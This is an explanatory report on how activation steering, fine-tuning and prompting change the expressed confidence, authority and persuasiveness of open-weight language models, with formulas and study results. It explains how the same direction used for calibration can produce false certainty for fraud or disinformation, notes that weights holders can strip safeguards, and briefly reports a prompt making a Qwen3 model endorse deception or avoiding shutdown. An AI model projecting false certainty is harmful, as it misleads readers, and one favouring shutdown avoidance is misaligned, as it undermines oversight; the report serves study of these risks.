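# Misuse of confidence and tone controls in open-weight language models

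## Who can change a model's tone, and what that means

Confidence and tone controls change how sure, expert or warm a language model sounds, without necessarily changing what it has learned. Whoever runs a model can choose whether it gives the same wrong date for a battle with an apology or with complete assurance. Researchers developed many of these controls to make models express uncertainty more accurately, but people can also use them to make a model sound certain or official while it spreads a falsehood or asks a stranger for money. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for such misuse and cut it off, but it cannot do this for copies that others have downloaded. The misuse of tone is therefore largely a problem with open-weight models.

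### Open-weight models in late 2026

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text the model writes in response to what it reads. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. Many developers call these models "open source", but in AI the phrase mainly means open weights, according to People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). The developer may still keep the training data and code private. A closed model's weights stay on the company's servers, and users reach the model through a website, an app or an API (the interface through which other programs send it requests).

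The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and was 93 days behind. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Both indexes measure general capability, so they are weak evidence of how persuasively a model can write.

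Few people could run the leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at home. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* places it in the "3T" class, which means it has about three trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, it would take up three terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most users will rent such a model from a company with the hardware. Krywko (2026) wrote about the earlier Kimi K3 in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights lets other organizations host and modify the model themselves.

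People can run smaller models on their own computers, without a hosting company. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. The gap may hardly matter for changing tone, because some of the main experiments on expressed confidence used models with seven or eight billion weights, which fit on such a card.

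### Tokens, layers and activations

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model mixes in information from earlier tokens, does further arithmetic, and produces a new list of the same length, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations has 4,096 numbers.

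After the last layer, the model turns the activation of the most recent token into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Generating a twenty-token sentence therefore takes twenty passes through the layers, and anyone who can access the activations can alter them on every pass.

### Three ways to change tone

The simplest way to change a model's tone is with an instruction in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. If a user asks for a formal or cautious reply, the model usually complies.

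Fine-tuning is further training, on examples written in the desired tone. It changes the weights themselves, so the new tone persists without any instruction.

Activation steering leaves the prompt and the weights alone and alters the activations while the model writes. It requires a steering direction: a list of numbers, as long as an activation, that goes with some trait such as doubt. Researchers usually find one by comparing the activations behind doubtful and confident answers. The software then adds a multiple of the direction to the activation at one or more layers:

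h′ = h + α r

Here h is a token's original activation at a given layer, r is the steering direction, α is the steering strength and h′ is the activation the model then uses. In an example with three numbers instead of thousands, an activation of (0.2, −1.0, 0.5), a direction of (0.1, 0.3, 0) and a strength of 2 would give (0.4, −0.4, 0.5). A negative α pushes the activation the other way, so if r represents doubt, the text sounds more confident.

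Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM* that fine-tuning is expensive, typically requires many human-labeled examples and can accidentally strip out safety training. Prompting is cheap, but it can be hard to write a prompt that holds a tone consistently. Steering allows finer control but often works less well than a prompt. To find out why, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt changes the model's activations. It moves them strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the usual steering formula pushes equally hard at every token. They then trained a small add-on to estimate how hard to push at each token. It beat earlier steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of their three benchmarks.

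Users of a hosted service can always adjust the model's tone through the prompt, and often through ready-made settings too. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for warmth and enthusiasm, each with the options More, Default and Less, which change the style of the answers but not ChatGPT's capabilities. According to OpenAI, users can also pick a personality and adjust it further by typing instructions in a conversation.

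Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, but OpenAI is withdrawing this service from its self-serve platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and no customer can begin a new fine-tuning job there from January 6, 2027. Where hosted fine-tuning is available, the altered model stays on the provider's servers.

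Users of a hosted model normally cannot steer it, because steering requires access to the model's activations. Whoever runs the model decides whether to provide that access, and standard software does not make it easy. Ko and Chen (2026) note in *vLLM Hook v0* that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, restricts changes to a model's internal states, and they wrote a plug-in to get around the restriction. Some hosted services have allowed steering. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire launched Ember, a service that let customers adjust internal features of the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B.

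Holding a model's weights expands the range of available tones less than one might expect, because an ordinary instruction can already make a hosted model sound confident, often more effectively than steering would. The larger gain is privacy and permanence, because no provider can see the instruction, refuse it or withdraw the model.

### Certainty, authority and persuasiveness

Consider one claim in hedged, neutral and emphatic form:

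- "I think the museum might close at five on Sundays."
- "The museum closes at five on Sundays."
- "The museum definitely closes at five on Sundays."

Each sentence gives the same closing time, with the same chance of being right. The sentences differ in certainty, or expressed confidence, which is how sure the text sounds. Words such as "might" and "I think" are hedges, which weaken a claim. Calibration is how closely expressed confidence matches how often the answers are right.

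Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, give certainty a formal definition by way of its opposite. If P is a claim, U the words that someone uses and C the context, then

verbal uncertainty = 1 − Pr(P | U, C)

where Pr is the probability that a listener would assign to the claim after hearing those words. Their example is the question of England's 29th largest city. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" leaves a listener less convinced than plain "Bournemouth". On this definition a bare statement already counts as confident, so a model can overstate its knowledge without a single "definitely". It only has to leave out the hedge.

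Authority is how expert or official the speaker sounds, and it can vary separately from certainty. Someone who says "I run the front desk, and I think we may close at five" sounds authoritative but not very certain. A passing stranger who insists on five o'clock sounds certain but has little authority. A setting for another trait may also change authority. In OpenAI's sample answers about job interviews, the version with less enthusiasm begins "Interview preparation is generally improved by researching the company". To many readers that will sound more like a handbook than a friend, although the menu has no setting for expertise.

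Persuasiveness is about a text's effect on its readers. The museum sentence persuades if people who had planned to come at half past five arrive earlier, which researchers can test by comparing them with similar people who never saw it. Text that argues for a position is a persuasion attempt, and its persuasive effect is the change in belief or behavior measured against such a comparison group.

The formal definition of certainty refers to what a listener would believe, so it nearly blurs the distinction between sounding sure and persuading people. In practice, Ji and colleagues had a second language model score the wording of each answer. Such scores agree well with human judgments of how assertive a text sounds, but they do not measure whether anyone changed their mind. An experiment in which steering raises these scores is therefore evidence that the answers sound surer, and a different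 experiment is needed to test whether they convince more people.

### From model to harm

A person who wants to deceive others with a model has to obtain one, set its tone, produce text, get the text to the targets, and then change what they believe or get them to do something, such as make a payment. Different institutions can interrupt different steps.

| Link | With a hosted model | After a download |
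|---|---|---|
| Obtain a model | The developer can refuse or close an account | The developer made its last decision when it released the weights |
| Set its tone | The developer chooses which settings to offer and which instructions the model should refuse | No outside check |
| Produce text | The developer can monitor use and update its safeguards | No outside check, unless a hosting company runs the model |
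| Deliver the text | Platforms, email services and phone companies can block messages and close accounts | Unchanged |
| Change a belief or obtain an action | A bank can question or hold a payment; a state can investigate and prosecute | Unchanged |

When someone downloads a model's weights, the developer loses control over that copy. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) explains that a provider offering a model only through an API keeps control of the weights and the software that runs them, and can monitor for misuse and improve safeguards over time. This control is partial, because users can still get bad behavior out of a hosted model with clever prompts. But someone who has the weights can remove the safeguards directly, which is usually easier and more reliable than prompting. Releasing a safer version later doesn't help much, because the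 old copies still work.

The loss of monitoring is less complete for the largest models. Someone who runs a small model on a gaming card has no provider, but someone who rents Kimi K3.1 Pro from a hosting company still has one. The host could in principle monitor use as the developer would have, though whether it does depends on the host and any law that applies to it.

States can set conditions on developers before a model is released and pursue offenders after harm occurs. Between those points, an operator who has downloaded the model still needs accounts, phone numbers or mailing lists to reach people. The companies that supply these can examine the operator's behavior without knowing which model wrote the text.

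A fraudster needs the victim to do something, usually send money, and a bank may be able to stop the transfer even after the victim believes the story. Disinformation can succeed without a transaction that an institution could block. Once a false claim reaches a reader, the only remaining protections are the reader's own judgment and any later corrections.

### Legitimate uses of the same controls

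Calibration is the use with the best evidence. Language models often state false things in an assured tone, and Ji and colleagues used steering to correct this. They estimated a model's doubt by asking it the same question several times and checking how widely the answers differed in meaning, then steered its wording toward that level of doubt. On three sets of trivia questions, the share of answers from Llama 3.1 8B that were confidently wrong fell from an average of 32.4% to 22.3%. Across the three models they tested, the average relative reduction was about 30%. However, the method also reduced Llama's correct answers from 48.5% to 46.4% and raised the share of questions it declined to answer from 19.1% to 27.9%.

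Accessibility is a reason to make a model hedge less. A reader who has a cognitive disability or is working in a second language may miss the main point among many qualifications. A model serves that reader better when it puts the answer first and uses short, direct sentences, as long as it still includes any doubt that matters.

A company may want its customer service model to keep a steady tone across thousands of conversations, warm with a worried customer and neutral about a refund. It may also have good reason to run the model on its own servers. People's Daily Online cites strict data privacy requirements as one such reason, and these would apply to a clinic or a lender that handles sensitive records. Fine-tuning lets such organizations adapt a model far beyond what a menu of styles allows. Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, released in Singapore in 2025, adapts Alibaba's open-weight Qwen to the languages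 of Southeast Asia.

These uses make it hard to deal with misuse by locking the controls. Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorized steerability, which lets builders and users get the behavior they intend, from unauthorized steerability, which lets attackers get behavior the builders disallow, and argues that open-weight models with one currently also have the other. In one test, a short addition to the prompt led a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to endorse conduct such as deception or avoiding shutdown in 81.69% of its responses, and an addition with the opposite aim cut the figure to 2.82%. The test covered only 76 scenarios, used an automated judge and did not involve tone. But the argument also applies to the steering formula, because a calibration researcher who adds doubt and a fraudster who removes it can use the same direction and differ only in the sign of α.

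## How a direction for expressed confidence is found and used

To find the direction r in the steering formula h′ = h + α r for expressed confidence, researchers use the difference-in-means method. They record a model's activations when it sounds unsure and when it sounds sure, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.

The method assumes that a trait such as doubt corresponds to a direction in activation space, an idea known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all of them are. Confidence steering needs only the weak form, because it requires just one feature, expressed confidence, to be approximately a direction.

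### Difference in means, step by step

Ji and colleagues started from three sets of trivia questions. They ranked the questions by how much doubt a second model found, on average, in the wording of the answers. The questions at the top formed the uncertain group and those at the bottom formed the certain group. For every question, the researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the question, just before the answer begins. At each layer they then computed:

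mean of uncertain group: m₁ = (1/N₁) Σ h(x), summed over the N₁ uncertain questions

mean of certain group: m₂ = (1/N₂) Σ h(x), summed over the N₂ certain questions

direction: r = (m₁ − m₂) / ‖m₁ − m₂‖

Here h(x) is the activation for question x, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by the length makes r one unit long, so α alone sets the size of the change to the activation. A single activation also reflects the topic and phrasing of its question. Averaging over many questions cancels most of those effects and leaves whatever consistently distinguishes the two groups.

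Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first standing for the model's internal accuracy signal and the second for expressed uncertainty. Two uncertain examples, (1, 4) and (3, 4), have a mean of (2, 4). Two certain ones, (1, 0) and (3, 2), have a mean of (2, 1). The difference is (0, 3), its length is 3, and the unit direction is (0, 1). Now take a new activation of (2, 3) and steer it with α = −2:

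(2, 3) + (−2)(0, 1) = (2, 1)

Expressed uncertainty falls from 3 to 1, while the first number stays at 2. The model now sounds as sure as it did in the certain group, but it is no more likely to be right than before.

The example works neatly because both groups have the same average in the first coordinate. Real groups may not, since the questions a model answers with doubt tend to be harder. If the mean of the certain group were (4, 1), the unit direction would be about (−0.55, 0.83), and the same push would give roughly (3.1, 1.3), raising the accuracy signal even though the model had learned nothing.

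### One direction for doubt in three models

Ji and colleagues tried the method on three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. From the middle layers onward, the activations for certain and uncertain questions formed two distinct clusters, and the directions found from the three question sets pointed nearly the same way. Adding the direction while a model wrote made its wording more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more confident. A larger α had a larger effect. Qwen responded less than the others because its activation vectors are larger in magnitude, so a change of the same size affects them proportionally less.

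A direction found on one set of questions also worked on two others. With a direction found on TriviaQA, Llama's rate of confidently wrong answers on NQ-Open fell from 40.2% to 26.2%, the same result as with a direction found on NQ-Open itself. On PopQA, the rate fell from 33.7% to 22.4% with the TriviaQA direction and to 21.6% with a direction found on PopQA.

These reductions come from the calibration method that cut confidently wrong answers by about 30% on average. It sets a separate strength for each question:

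α(x) = s(x) − v(x), limited to between 0 and a fixed maximum

Here s(x) measures how widely the model's repeated answers differ in meaning, and v(x) measures how much doubt its wording expresses, with s(x) rescaled so that the two are comparable. If the wording already expresses enough doubt, the rule does not steer the model, so the rule never makes an answer sound more confident.

Llama 3.1 8B's confidently wrong answers fell by an average of 10.1 points. About 6.7 points of that fall came from wrong answers the model stopped giving, and only 3.4 from wrong answers it still gave but now hedged. Part of the effect was also not specific to the doubt direction. When Ji and colleagues pushed the activations in random directions instead, confidently wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, nearly as low as the 19.0% they reached with the doubt direction. The evidence for a specific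 effect is strongest on the other two sets, where the doubt direction did much better than random ones.

### Comparing each question with itself

A different design removes the problem of harder and easier questions. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, gave a model the same question with 11 different instructions, which led it to state anything from very low to very high confidence. For each question q, they averaged the activations behind the high ratings and subtracted the average behind the low ones. They then averaged these differences over all Q questions that had ratings of both kinds:

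v = (1/Q) Σ (mean high-confidence activation for q − mean low-confidence activation for q)

This method, called contrastive steering, cancels each question's topic and difficulty because every question appears on both sides of the subtraction. The resulting direction may still contain traces of the instructions that produced the high and low ratings.

Miao and Ungar rescaled the direction to the average length of an activation at that layer, so a strength of α = 0.5 shifts an activation by half that length. Their direction also points toward confidence, while Ji and colleagues' direction points toward doubt. The same value of α therefore means different things in the two studies.

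Miao and Ungar asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could answer a question correctly, without answering it. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B's average rating was 48.1% without steering. Steering moved that average down to 17.8% or up to 87.7%. With steering, Mistral's average ranged from 34.5% to 94.5%, and Qwen's only from 45.5% to 67.8%. A direction found using only mathematics problems also worked on trivia, so the effect does not depend on mathematical notation or on one kind of question.

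These were base models, which have been trained only to continue text. The chat versions have had further training to follow instructions, and their stated confidence was much higher before any steering. For the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 87.8%. Steering with a direction taken from the base model could lower that to 11.4% but could raise it only to 95.8%. Someone who wants a chat model to report high confidence in everything may hardly need to steer it.

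### Accuracy and stated confidence point in different directions

Miao and Ungar also looked for an internal accuracy signal. They had each model answer every question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict that share. The prompt for this test never mentioned confidence. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. The activations contained a good deal of information about whether the model would be right, but the model's stated confidence reflected it poorly.

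A second probe predicted the stated confidence. To compare the two, Miao and Ungar computed the cosine between their lists of weights, a and c:

cos(a, c) = (a · c) / (‖a‖ ‖c‖)

The dot product a · c multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A cosine of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, −1 means they point in opposite directions, and 0 means they are at right angles, or orthogonal. The cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

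A little algebra shows why this matters for steering. If a is a unit direction for accuracy and r a unit direction for confidence, then after steering the accuracy signal reads

a · (h + α r) = a · h + α (a · r)

When a · r is close to zero, the last term is small, so changing α can greatly change the stated confidence while leaving the accuracy signal almost unchanged.

However, a cosine below 0.04 shows only that the two signals are about as unrelated as two random directions would be. It isn't evidence of a special mechanism that keeps them apart. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly orthogonal. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, their cosine is typically about 0.016 in size. Miao and Ungar also compared ten directions for each signal instead of one, and the result was again close to what random directions would give.

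The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the method for finding them. When Miao and Ungar subtracted means instead of training probes, the cosine between the two directions in the same model reached 0.26. The directions are still closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but steering uses directions found by subtracting means, so it will usually disturb the accuracy signal a little.

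Steering can change the answers even if the two directions are exactly perpendicular, because the steered activation passes through the remaining layers, which can mix the two signals again. In a test on medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found that removing a direction associated with one type of failure cut accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On a smaller sample, removing any of ten random directions never reduced accuracy as much. The failure direction was not a confidence direction, but the result shows that a direction found by subtracting means can overlap with computation the model needs.

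### Honest calibration and false certainty

Miao and Ungar used the separation to make models more honest. Their method uses the accuracy probe to estimate how likely the model is to get a question right. It then looks up the steering strength that, on average, makes the model state that percentage, and applies it. This lowers overconfident ratings and raises underconfident ones.

They scored the results by expected calibration error. This sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

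ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If a model gives 90% confidence on each of a hundred questions and gets 60 right, its calibration error is 30 points. On mathematics problems, steering cut this error from 14.9 points to 3.7 for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

The same separation allows false certainty. The probe supplies the target for an honest rating, but the steering formula does not require the target to come from the probe. Whoever runs the model can ignore the probe and aim for high confidence on every question, including those that the probe would mark as likely errors. False certainty is also easier to produce than honest calibration because it needs only the direction, without a good estimate of accuracy and a different steering strength for each question.

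If steering leaves the accuracy signal intact, a defender with access to the activations could in principle use that signal, which the deceiver ignores, to find that a confident answer is probably wrong. In practice, the person running the model has that access, and the reader sees only the text.

### When a model answers and rates itself together

In the experiments described so far, the model rated its confidence in one run and solved the problem in another, so steering the first run could not harm the second. Miao and Ungar also had the model state its confidence and then solve the problem in the same response. The directions for confidence and accuracy, which had been weakly aligned, were now largely opposed, with a cosine as low as −0.63. In this setting, stronger steering of the stated confidence caused larger drops in accuracy.

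The two-number example shows how this could happen. If confidence and accuracy have a cosine of −0.63, then doubt and accuracy have a cosine of +0.63, and the unit direction for doubt is about (0.63, 0.78) instead of (0, 1). Subtracting twice that direction from (2, 3) gives roughly (0.74, 1.44). Expressed uncertainty falls as before, but the accuracy signal now also falls by more than half, from 2 to about 0.74.

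Miao and Ungar suspect, but did not test, that signs of effort in the activations are mistaken for signs of competence, which would raise the stated confidence most on the problems a model finds hardest. Whatever the cause, the result matters for misuse because a scam message or false news story has its claims and its tone in the same text. Losing accuracy may not bother a deceiver who does not care about truth, but it matters more to one who needs plausible detail around a single lie.

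### Where a model computes its confidence

Ratings and answers can vary independently, partly because the model computes them at different moments. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They gave the model a trivia question, its own short answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. Steering at the line break, before the model had read the request, changed the rating. Steering one token later did not, nor did steering at the token that produces the first word of the answer.

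The researchers then took the activation at the line break from a question with a low rating and inserted it into a question with a high one. The rating dropped, although the question and answer were unchanged. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer right after finishing it, stores the result at the next token, and retrieves it when asked. The stored evaluation also reflects more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, which explained 10% of the variation in ratings, while the activation at the line break explained 38%.

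Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence ratings to parts of two smaller models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They took cases where the model was confidently wrong, swapped in the correct answer, and kept those where its stated confidence then fell sharply. Comparing the two versions showed which connections inside the model raised the rating. Fewer than 0.6% of connections, mainly in the middle and late layers, accounted for most of the effect. Cutting them removed 74% to 79% of each model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones. Steering ten of the components involved reduced calibration error on PopQA from 49 points to 11 in Qwen and from 57 points to 2 in Llama.

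That last figure may overstate how well the method works. Zhao and colleagues applied the direction at the same strength on every question, so the error could have fallen only because the model now gives every answer a low confidence rating. A model that is right 20% of the time and always says "20%" has a calibration error of zero, but its ratings don't show which answers are more likely to be right.

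Cruder changes can seriously reduce a model's accuracy. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) switched off attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, to see which of them cause confident errors. Switching off all the heads that seemed to promote such errors left the model with 20% accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Switching off a smaller, carefully chosen set left accuracy at 61% and calibration error at 5 points. Confidence may depend on a small part of the model, but that part also has other functions.

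### Confidence and the decision to answer

A model's confidence also affects whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers, all of them correct, so that the contrast would reflect confidence and not accuracy. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% when steered most strongly toward doubt, and 7.0% when steered most strongly toward confidence.

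Among the questions it did answer, accuracy fell from 59.2% at the doubtful extreme to 53.7% at the confident one. But the model answered far more questions at the confident extreme, so out of every 100 questions, wrong answers rose from about 14 to 43 and right answers from about 20 to 50. The most likely explanation is that steering toward confidence made the model guess more often without changing the information it had learned.

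*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will give its answer than of whether that answer is correct. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model decided whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well the ratings predicted this decision and how well they predicted correctness. For correctness, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. On average, AUROC was 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness.

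Kumaran trained two probes on activations from Gemma 4 31B, one to predict whether the model would withhold its answer and the other to predict whether the answer was correct. The activations came from just after the answer, before the model had been told that it could withhold it. The decision probe scored 0.94 and the correctness probe only 0.66, and their directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01). This extends the separation found by Miao and Ungar to a newer model about four times as large, although the decision probe's direction represents willingness to commit to an answer rather than a stated percentage.

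Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along a direction for stated confidence, after removing the part it shared with a second measure of confidence based on the probabilities of the possible answers. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model already seldom abstained. In Gemma 3 the two measures overlapped so heavily, with a cosine of about 0.80, that Kumaran did not try to separate them. Stated confidence can therefore be easier to adjust on its own in one model than in another, even between two generations of the same family.

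### From ratings and short answers to prose

Most of this evidence concerns percentages, multiple-choice answers or replies of a few words. Kumaran and colleagues studied ratings and checked that the answers contained no hedges, so their study provides no direct evidence about tone. Ji and colleagues did measure wording, but only in answers no longer than a sentence, which they list as a limitation. Nobody in these studies steered a disinformation article or a fraudulent email, which is much longer.

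Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) ran the most direct test of whether different forms of confidence go together, in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*. They gave Qwen3 4B short stories in which an object is hidden in one of several places. The model should write that the object "is" in a place when the clues leave only that one, and that it "might" be there when they leave two. They also used the stories to test whether the model would say "I don't know" or give a confidence score below 5 out of 5.

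The researchers identified 20 internal features that promote wording that expresses doubt. They strengthened them in the cases where the model had been wrongly certain.

| Form of confidence | Cases where the model was wrongly certain | Errors corrected by strengthening the 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Wording ("is" or "might be") | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| Saying "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

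The features found from wording carried over partly to abstention and hardly at all to numerical confidence. Mazzaccara and colleagues point out that the model gave the top score such a high probability that steering could not shift it to another score. A method that works on wording may therefore fail on percentages, and there is no reason to assume that the reverse is any safer. Miao and Ungar produced large shifts in stated confidence, which show that a model can be made to report a different number but are only indirect evidence that its prose would sound different.

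In the same experiment, the researchers took stories that the model had handled correctly and switched off the 20 features. The share of answers that expressed uncertainty fell from 99% to zero, and the model wrote that the object "is" in a place where it only might be. Switching off the 20 features most associated with certainty had no effect. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that an assertive tone is this model's default and that doubt is a small addition to it. If larger models work the same way, removing doubt from their answers should be easier than adding it.

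In freer answers, however, steering toward doubt sometimes changed more than the tone. When asked whether someone could start a fire using kindling, the model changed little besides its tone, going from "someone can start a fire" to "someone could start a fire". When asked about eating soup with a bucket, it first answered that someone technically could, but after steering it commented on the question instead, calling it playful or hypothetical. Such changes could add up over several paragraphs, because the model generates each word based on the ones before it.

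Longer texts also contain more than one kind of uncertainty. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt, and builds a separate direction for each from words that express it. Steering models along these directions made them hesitate even on simple questions. If doubt has several components, the single direction from Ji and colleagues may combine them in a way that suits trivia, where the usual problem is a missing fact. It could work less well on a news report, where a writer may need to report that two witnesses disagree.

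The result is also harder to measure, because a paragraph has to be scored, whereas a percentage can be read directly. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) explains that earlier researchers checked their automated scores against human ratings of only 18 expressions, such as "almost certain" and "probably", which is too few to cover ordinary conversation. An essay might contain none of these expressions and still sound doubtful. It might also state one claim flatly and qualify the next, a difference that a single score for the whole text would miss.

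There may also be less doubt to remove than one would expect. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how models word their answers when nobody asks about confidence. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, so removing every hedge would change the wording of only about one wrong answer in four. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging only weakly predicted whether an answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.56. When questions left out information needed to answer them, models mentioned the gap or stated what they were assuming in only 27 of 471 attempts.

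## Steering toward authority and persuasiveness, and where it fails

A model can sound more certain by leaving out "might", but no single change of wording makes a text authoritative or persuasive, because writers persuade in different ways, such as by citing statistics or telling a sad story.

This variety is a problem for steering because the difference-in-means method averages over examples. Suppose that, compared with neutral text, arguments from evidence shift an activation by (3, 0) and emotional appeals shift it by (0, 3). The average of the two shifts is (1.5, 1.5), which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. With ten equally common ways to persuade, whose shifts are the same size and at right angles to one another, the cosine would fall to 1/√10, or about 0.32. Steering along the average would add a little of each kind of persuasion.

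Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. For each set, they built a direction from pairs of answers, one that showed the trait and one that did not. They found that steering had larger effects and backfired less often when the pairs differed in a consistent direction.

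### Two kinds of assertive text

Assertiveness can mean certainty or persuasive force. Tsujimura and Tagade (2025), in *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components*, investigated whether a model represents the two separately. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 to predict human ratings of assertiveness for 645 texts, including newspaper comments and arguments from Reddit, then recorded the model's activations for each text.

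Tsujimura and Tagade next looked for the score that best divided the texts into two groups with different activations. That score put 620 texts on the less assertive side and only 25 on the more assertive side. The 25 formed two clusters on a two-dimensional map that places texts with similar activations close together. Tsujimura and Tagade used summaries from ChatGPT to help label one cluster emotional and the other logical. The split resembles the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people respond either to evidence and argument or to feelings and superficial cues.

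They then removed the direction for each cluster from the activations and measured how much worse the model's predictions became, using the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ (predicted score − human score)² )

Removing the emotional direction worsened predictions for the less assertive texts and the emotional cluster, while removing the logical direction mainly affected the logical cluster. Expressions of certainty partly overlapped with the logical cluster but had little influence on the predictions, which suggests that sounding sure is only a small part of what the raters meant by assertive.

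This is thin evidence for two usable controls. The clusters are based on 25 texts, their names come from another model's summaries, and maps of this kind can make groups look more distinct than they are. The experiment also measured errors in a predicted score without having the model write anything, so it is unknown whether adding the emotional direction would make the model's prose more emotional.

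### Authority, analogy and emotion

There is even less direct evidence about authority. Two studies from 2026 built directions related to it, but both examined how much a model defers to experts rather than how expert its own writing sounds. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) applied difference in means to answers written in the style of a professor and of a high-school student. The result may well be a direction for sounding learned, but the study subtracted it to test whether the model would become less willing to accept an expert's word.

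*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 gave a wrong answer about 13% of the time when the prompt suggested that answer in hedged words, 21% when the wording was assertive, and 67% when the prompt attributed it to an authority. The researchers found a direction that tracked whether a prompt contained an endorsement, but removing it reduced the model's rate of following a wrong source on trivia questions only from 58.7% to 55.8%.

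*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) comes closest to testing official-sounding prose. It steered summaries toward simpler or more complex language. Given both steering and a matching instruction, Llama 3.2 3B wrote that the United States was "precipitating a global economic calamity" in the complex version and "close to causing a big economic problem" in the simple one. Many readers would find the first more official, though also more pompous. But the study scored readability, and a text can be hard to read without sounding expert.

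There is better evidence for steering narrower rhetorical habits, such as explaining by analogy. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) used requests for analogies and requests for literal explanations to build a steering direction for analogy. Steering with it improved the analogies in all seven instruction-tuned models tested, but asking for an analogy in the prompt worked better in every one. Human raters, scoring analogy quality from 1 to 5, gave the literal answers 1.32, the steered answers 3.16 and the prompted answers 3.80. Subtracting the direction weakened analogies in answers that would normally contain them, and random directions of the same length had no effect.

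About 10% of the analogy direction's length came from the word "Imagine", and at high strengths the model's text broke down. Xu fixed this by removing the part of the direction that promoted the word, but the Gemma models still got worse beyond a moderate strength. The direction also existed in the base versions of Gemma, but steering with it did little, so a trait's direction can exist before training to follow instructions makes it usable.

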